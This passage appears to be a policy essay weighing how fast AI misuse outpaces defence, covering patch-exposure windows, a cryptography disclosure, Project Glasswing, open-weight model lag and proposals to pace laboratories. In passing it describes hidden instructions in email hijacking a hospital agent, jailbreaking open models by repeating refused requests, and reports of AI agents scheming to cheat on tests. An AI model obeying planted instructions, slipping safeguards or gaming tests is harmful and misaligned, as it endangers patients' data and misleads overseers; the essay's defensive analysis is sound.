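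In the PHP case, the window depends heavily on who installs the fix. A website on a large host that received the fix early had no window after the announcement. For an owner who installed it within minutes of its release, d is 0. If the attacker whom Amazon noticed on 17 October had a working method, a is −4, and the window is four days, which the owner could not have shortened. Owners of versions older than 7.4 are worse off, because the flaws go back to PHP 5.4 but the emergency fixes did not cover their versions. They have to upgrade PHP itself first and check that their website still works.

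The calculation combines figures that were not meant to be combined. ENISA asked service providers about critical systems in general, and nobody has shown that schools with PaperCut are equally slow. "More than three months" could mean four months or two years. The value of a comes from a single attacker, and another may be faster, or there may never be another.

A more basic problem with using these figures as evidence about AI diffusion is that d measures how long organisations take to install an update, which doesn't require AI. A school that had switched on automatic updates, or moved to the version of PaperCut that the company hosts, could have been safe without any AI product. The cases show that attackers with AI are faster than ordinary maintenance, but not that victims would have done better if they had adopted AI sooner.

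Testing that would require comparing similar organisations that do and do not use AI in their security work, and there is little such evidence. GreyNoise points out that most public tests of AI in computer security measure attacking skills, such as writing exploits, and few measure whether a model can help to detect or investigate an attack. GreyNoise has started to publish scores for 46 models on three defensive tasks. These should eventually show what the tools can do, but not how long organisations such as hospitals take to buy them.

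### Weak cryptography and a slow replacement

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. As far as anyone knows, defenders found these weaknesses before attackers did. The companies told the US government before announcing the discovery. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

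Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard banks and online shops rely on. The weaknesses also do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

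The replacement therefore already exists, which puts defenders in an unusually good position. The United States published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, but a 2022 presidential memorandum had set 2035 as the goal for moving federal systems to such methods. Cryptography is built into browsers, bank cards, medical devices and factory equipment, and both ends of a connection have to support a new method before either can drop the old one. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, but a hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner will have to wait for the manufacturer to support the new methods.

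Secrecy adds a complication that the exposure window misses. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a way to break the encryption becomes available. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this problem in connection with quantum computers. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years needed to switch to new cryptography, and z the years until attackers can break the old kind. There is a problem if

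x + y > z

Suppose patients' records must stay secret for 20 years, a hospital needs five years to switch, and attackers need ten. The exposure window is zero because the hospital finishes five years ahead of the attackers. But a record sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 25, and anyone who has stored a copy can read it from year 10, so it is exposed for 15 years. Even if the hospital switched today, records it sent yesterday would be exposed for ten years.

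The companies have withheld the details needed to tell whether this applies to the December discovery. Cryptography can keep messages secret or prove who sent them. If the weaknesses affect only the second use, old recordings are mostly useless to an attacker, and finishing the switch in time is enough.

Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they briefed can estimate z well, either. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, especially as open-weight models are only some months behind. But the companies used models stronger than any on sale, and turning a mathematical weakness into a practical attack can take much more work. Delay helps defenders here only if they use the time to replace old equipment. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the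 switch.

### Where attackers are slow as well

Unlike a break-in over a network, a biological attack depends on materials, equipment and practical skill, so AI can shorten only some of the steps. If a hypothetical group needed six months of reading and planning and 30 months of physical work, AI that made the planning ten times faster would cut the total from 36 months to 30.6, or by 15%.

Money and education are not always enough to carry out a successful biological attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, as well as its own laboratories, but when its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo in 1993, nobody fell ill. The strain was one used to vaccinate animals. The cult still killed people in the Tokyo subway two years later, using a chemical weapon.

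The Aum example is limited as evidence about AI because a capable model may help a group notice its mistakes, which could shorten the physical work as well as the planning. It is also weak evidence about trained scientists who already have the practical skill. The 15% saving would be much too low if automated laboratories became common and accepted orders without careful checks. In that case, slow diffusion of AI and robotics through ordinary laboratories would delay the point at which an attack became feasible.

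Defence against a biological attack is slow too. A vaccine has to go through trials, factories have to make it, and health services have to give it to people. If attackers need three years to prepare an attack and defenders need five to prepare for it, the exposure window is two years, even though many obstacles slowed the attackers.

Influence operations fall in between. Writing a false article takes an AI model seconds, but getting people to believe it can take months. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, both of which combined ChatGPT with older methods (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

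The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which hardly anyone seems to have noticed.

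AI could produce the comments almost without help, but they achieved the least. The forgeries and articles did better because they came with an institution or byline that people might trust, which took human effort to build. This suggests that attackers had adopted AI quickly but had not overcome their main obstacle, finding an audience. The evidence is limited, since OpenAI describes only two campaigns and a denial by officials does not show that the public believed the story.

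### What the reports leave out

OpenAI can describe only campaigns that used its own models and that it caught. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't appear in its reports. Most of the evidence on both attackers and defenders has similar gaps, and the resulting errors aren't all in the same direction.

Failed attacks seldom make news. Imagine that 100 groups try AI-assisted attacks and ten succeed. If the public hears about six of the successes and five of the 90 failures, the attacks appear to work 55% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. Anyone who collects cases from headlines will then overestimate how much AI has helped attackers. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

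Spies, however, try to stay unnoticed, so the reported cases may understate both the number of espionage attacks and the skill of the people behind them. GreyNoise could describe the PaperCut campaign in such detail because it was already following one of the attacker's addresses. A more careful attacker might have broken into the same schools and left no public trace.

Good defence is even less visible. When a web host installed the PHP fix before 21 October, its customers came to no harm and no newspaper reported it. If AI helps a software maker remove a flaw before release, there is not even a warning to count. A list of notable incidents will therefore almost always make defenders look slower than they are. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise attacks, but their customers' logs are often the only data available.

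Early reports also often mistake missing evidence for good news. On 22 October, officials in three countries had seen no successful use of the PHP flaws, but the story of the firewalls came out six days later. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) is careful not to make this mistake. Its decoy servers recorded the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, but they only imitate a vulnerable server, so no attack on them could have succeeded, however skilled the attacker.

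Sensors that are truly vulnerable, like some of GreyNoise's, give better evidence because they record both failed and successful attacks. But they attract attackers who try every address on the internet, and a group that selects its targets has no reason to visit them. The evidence therefore shows that some attackers use AI well and quickly, but it is too weak to establish whether attackers as a group are ahead of defenders.

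### Which misuse waits for adoption

Some kinds of misuse can't happen until ordinary organisations have adopted AI, while others hardly depend on that adoption. The following table is based on reasoning guided by the cases above.

| Kind of misuse | What it has to wait for | Does slow adoption elsewhere postpone it? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through flaws in existing software | An attacker with a capable model | No |
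| Fraud and forged documents | A capable model and a way to reach victims | No |
| Biological attack | Materials, equipment and practical skill | Only if attackers would rely on automated laboratories |
| Tricking an organisation's own AI agents | Agents with access to something valuable | Yes |
| Surveillance by a government agency | The agency's own adoption of AI | Yes |

Banning AI at every school targeted in the PaperCut campaign would not have changed the attack, because the attacker only needed the schools to be running an old version of the printing software.

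An AI agent that reads a hospital's email and can open patients' records gives criminals a new way to reach those records, by sending a message with hidden instructions that the agent may obey. A hospital without such an agent doesn't have this problem, and one that waits two years may get an agent that is harder to fool. Narayanan and Kapoor's general optimism about delay seems justified for this kind of attack, although they don't base their argument about misuse on that optimism. Delay doesn't protect the hospital if staff connect agents to their work accounts without asking.

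Slow adoption also delays abuses by large organisations, because they must do much of the same purchasing, training and reorganising as a hospital. For example, a police force that wants AI to watch every camera in a city must first connect the cameras. Some security services probably adopt AI much faster than the average agency, though, and they are also the least likely to answer surveys about their adoption.

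## Whether policy can speed defence without speeding misuse

Slow adoption of AI spares people some surveillance when police delay buying AI cameras, but it leaves hospitals exposed to hackers when they delay improving their security. Governments and AI companies can try to make the delay shorter for defenders than for attackers. Economists have mostly studied the simpler question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous.

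### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, such as health care, banking and schools. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is discovered to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. In one of the paper's examples, secondary schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

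At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike. Each quiet year makes people a little more confident:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, the probability μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, so if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

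In simplified form, a sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (later losses if stuck)

where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The later losses are largest where the technology would do most damage, so the safest sectors should switch first. The others follow as μ falls and the technology improves.

In the example, η is one half, and the damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. With these numbers, the full version of the condition gives the following dates.

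| Sectors that should have switched | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The safest | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption starts late and then accelerates. In the middle column, half the sectors switch within 17 years of the first, and the rest switch over the next eight years.

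Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should take longer to spread to every sector. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a dangerous sector that cannot stop using a fast-improving technology loses more. Waiting also sacrifices relatively less, because more of the technology's value lies in the distant future. The safest sectors should still adopt sooner when the technology improves faster. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster improvement is always a reason to adopt earlier.

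The 43 years is not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress how uncertain all these numbers are. They also note that faster adoption can become the better choice if regulation can prevent misuse.

Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too early, because each considers only the damage it suffers itself. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social network. Taxing every sector's use of AI at the same rate would slow adoption but not change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the others use it freely. They compare this to the EU AI Act's stricter treatment of high-risk uses.

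### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In this model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and argues that the case for delay depends on it. Drug trials are a good example, because a medicine works in much the same way after approval as in the trial. Where AI interacts with human behaviour, laboratory tests may miss the effects that matter. A test of an AI tutor on a few pupils can't show what happens to exams and motivation once the whole school has one.

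Suppose instead that people discover a harm only by using AI, and that the chance of noticing it equals the share of hospitals using it. In this invented example, full adoption brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, and there is a 30% chance that AI also does 36 units of damage per period. The expected damage is 10.8 units per period, which exceeds the benefit, so a hospital board that could learn nothing would refuse. Adopting in the first period lets the hospitals learn before the second. The total over both periods is as follows.

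| Hospitals that adopt in the first period | They can withdraw AI later | They can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| All | 6.2 | −1.6 |

If hospitals can withdraw AI, they should all adopt it immediately, even though they expect a small loss in the first period. If they can't, a trial in about half of them is best. Gans finds more generally that when harms appear only through use, the chance to learn about them encourages adoption by people who would otherwise have refused. Where adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn slows adoption by people who would otherwise have adopted everywhere.

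Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something, and they propose studying experiments in a few sectors in later work. The two papers are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, and much depends on whether people can stop using AI after adopting it. In the example, being able to withdraw AI raises the best available result from 0.75 to 6.2. A hospital that tries AI while keeping its doctors practised at working without it may gain more than one that only waits.

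Neither model describes misuse well, because both assume that the damage depends on how widely people adopt the technology, so a society can limit it by adopting more slowly. The schools in the PaperCut campaign became victims without needing to use AI, and no regulator could have made the attacker wait. For this kind of harm, the order in which people get a capability matters more than how fast it spreads overall.

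### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company released it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan among the partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, because it expected such abilities to spread soon to people who would not use them safely. According to IAPS, it committed $100 million in usage credits to the participants and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

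Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs to those projects went much more slowly. The table shows the status on 22 May.

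| Open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The count was early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is made public, and it probably missed some unannounced repairs. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary model already on sale.

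In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier calls the programme a public relations success and finds it suspicious that so few of the flaws had patches. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The evidence favours Anthropic on that point, at least for complete attacks. IAPS reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. His complaint about the patches is stronger, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it.

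The first partners were mostly large technology companies. IAPS noticed that the group seemed to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose equipment controls power stations, waterworks and factories. Operators are slow to update such equipment, and only 15% of the 150 in one survey installed patches at least monthly. IAPS also could not tell how much of the help would reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

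In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*). This filled part of the gap in access. Applicants must meet Anthropic's security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). That rule is sensible because the model is a target for theft, but it probably excludes the small hospitals and schools with the weakest defences. Any protection they get from the project would then depend on whether their suppliers are members.

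Members also have to be free to share what they learn. Quartz reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected to contracts that could stop a participant from warning others about an urgent danger. If a bank finds a flaw in a program used by thousands of clinics, it can do little to help them unless it is allowed to tell someone.

### How long the head start lasts

An early-access programme gives defenders an advantage only until attackers get a model of similar ability, most likely an open-weight one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026) puts the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed models in computer security. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

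Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a slightly shorter gap that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from short, separate tasks and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI used a different test, so its figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

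Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with one from DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Repeating a refused request a few times was enough to get past the open models' safeguards.

IAPS calculated in April that Chinese models could match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. If so, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of about seven months, and those who joined in June had about five. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that nobody can now confine such abilities to well-meaning users. That is probably right in the long run, but five months is enough for a browser maker to repair hundreds of flaws. It is not enough for the many service providers that take over three months to patch critical systems, because they can't start until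 someone has found the flaw and written the fix.

Even for those who would finish in time, the head start can be shorter than it looks, because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who works this way doesn't have to match the model that found the flaw. Suppose a software maker needs two months to find and repair a flaw, and a clinic needs another four to install the repair. The clinic would finish just before open-weight models catch up, but it would be exposed for most of its four months, however early the software maker started.

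Early access therefore helps most where one company can find a flaw, fix it and deliver the update to all users within days. Elsewhere, early access has to be combined with faster installation of updates.

### Fixing software at the source

A clinic doesn't need to install a repair for a flaw that never reached it. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws a year and a clinic takes 60 days to install each fix. Counting every flaw separately, the clinic is exposed for 600 flaw-days a year. If it works twice as fast, the total falls to 300. If the maker removes eight of the ten flaws before release, the total falls to 120 for this clinic and every other customer, and none of them has to do anything. (The numbers are invented.)

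Formal verification is the most thorough way to do this. Testing can miss the input that breaks a program, but a formal proof shows that the program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so long. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that other programmers use in their software. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude sometimes had to fix a bug before it could complete a proof. One proof shows that no single-threaded test program built from a library for RISC-V chips can crash with a memory error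 on any input up to a set size.

That example also shows that a proof guarantees only what it states. This one doesn't cover longer inputs or other kinds of error, and no proof about a library can stop a nurse from giving a password to a caller. Old equipment will also keep running old versions. But proofs address the problem that Glasswing ran into with open-source software, where each flaw that AI finds creates work for an overloaded maintainer. A proof that rules out a whole class of flaws reduces the maintainer's later work.

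Governments can help by paying both the researchers who find flaws in open-source software and the maintainers who fix them, as a German programme does. IAPS recommends copying that programme. It also wants the American government to buy only from contractors who meet standards for secure development, which would give software makers a reason to prevent flaws even if their other customers never ask about security.

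### Resilience or nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience. In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast resilience with nonproliferation, policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it relies on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and controlling them has still taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such physical bottleneck. To keep an ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. It would have to tighten these restrictions as the technology improved, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could make them ineffective. The American government once placed similar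 restrictions on encryption software, which later made online banking possible, but court rulings and officials undid them.

Resilience means spreading defences across many institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, even if the attacker uses none.

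The two policies fail differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 95% chance of holding back for a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If even one publishes, everyone gets the model. But a resilience programme that reaches only 60% of hospitals still makes those hospitals safer.

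But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. They call the results so far "underwhelming" and say this is because too many people in the American government can block a decision and procedures keep multiplying. IAPS notes, for example, that a centre that helps state and local governments with computer security had lost funding, that the national databases of software flaws had financial problems, and that an important law on sharing information about attacks was due to expire in September 2026.

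Their case has a serious weakness. They expect AI to change jobs slowly because institutions are slow, but they rely on many of the same institutions to protect people from misuse. If a hospital needs five years to adopt AI on its wards, a policy requiring every hospital to improve its security may take about as long.

Some parts of resilience avoid this problem because they depend on relatively few organisations. A few companies make most of the synthetic DNA that a government would want screened, and a few dozen software makers and cloud providers could protect a large share of hospitals. Governments that want results within months should probably start with these companies. Thousands of hospitals still need to train staff and replace old equipment, but governments should not count on that work being finished in time to defend against a model that criminals can download within a year.

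Controls on AI companies need institutions too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for regulating the most capable models. It finds that the necessary measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment organisations mostly don't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to create many of them. Congress can move quickly at first. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of the most capable AI, went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI legislation had still largely stalled in late November, four months after the bill's introduction.

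### Holding models back to buy time

The strongest reason to restrict a release is that nobody can reverse it. AISI points out that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, improve the safeguards or take the model back, but a developer who holds a model back can still release it later. Acemoglu and Lensman are cautious for the same reason, though they consider a whole economy rather than a single release.

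A restriction also delays attackers more than the defenders who get early access, which slow diffusion doesn't do. If a company gives a model to software makers six months before releasing it to the public, they can start using it for defence while attackers wait. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. If that was right, an immediate public release would have let attackers misuse the model as soon as defenders could use it.

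Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress in June to regulate such decisions by law. Independent experts would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could delay or block a release that threatened a catastrophe. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

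Kapoor and Narayanan think that tests before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, so they are less opposed to this kind of policy than their general argument suggests. They object to trying to keep a capability out of reach permanently, and expect a restriction to delay access by a few months at most. The remaining disagreement is about how much a few months would help. They may help a software maker with an early copy of the model a great deal, but a school that hears nothing until the public release benefits only from what its suppliers have fixed.

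Delaying access to AI also delays its benefits to honest users. In the earlier illustration of slow adoption, AI eventually raised output by 10%. In that case, a three-month delay to its entire spread would cost 2.5% of one year's output. Withholding a single model should cost much less, since people can keep using the previous one. But repeated delays add up, and they favour large companies with early access over start-ups without it. They also do little good unless defenders use the time, so it would make sense to tie any restriction to a list of systems that someone must repair before the restriction ends.

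### Slowing the laboratories

All these measures apply after a laboratory has built a model. Slow diffusion hardly affects development, because laboratories can use a new model to build the next one as soon as it works. Some people therefore also want to limit how fast laboratories develop models.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In a September letter, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together on the problem (New York State Assembly, 2026). They cited reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies.

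*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he does not want a general pause. His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. A laboratory with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

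Such a wait would delay each new model for attackers and defenders alike. A single delay would only postpone the exposure window, but repeated delays between models would give defenders time to recover from one model before the next arrives. If each new generation opens a six-month exposure window, defenders are always exposed when generations arrive every six months, but only two thirds of the time when they arrive every nine months. These numbers are invented, and a 90-day wait would probably add less than 90 days to the gap between models, because the laboratory could do other work in the meantime.

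The plan could also shorten the defenders' head start. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium in September and warned about China. If American laboratories waited 90 days per generation and Chinese ones did not, a lead of six or seven months would disappear after little more than two generations. The lead would last longer if Chinese laboratories depend on American models for part of their progress. The employees are trying to avoid this problem by calling for an international effort, but that needs an agreement that doesn't exist yet.

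David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In October he had already attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that defined frontier models by the same threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he predicted that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley.

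Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds, which will catch smaller companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's June proposal limited the problem by exempting companies with modest revenue and research budgets, and a bill without that exemption would deserve his criticism more. The charge of regulatory capture fits Amodei's plan for compulsory testing better than his 60-to-90-day wait. Testing costs a small company a larger share of its income than a big one, while the wait would mostly hold back whoever has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic or OpenAI.

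Sacks also told Amodei in September that the leading laboratories could slow down without anyone's permission. A laboratory that did so alone might fall behind, and rivals that agreed to slow down together could break competition law. Saunders notes that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the laboratories wanted, but the AI bill due for a vote that week was about who pays for their electricity. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any law they pass will probably still need the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.
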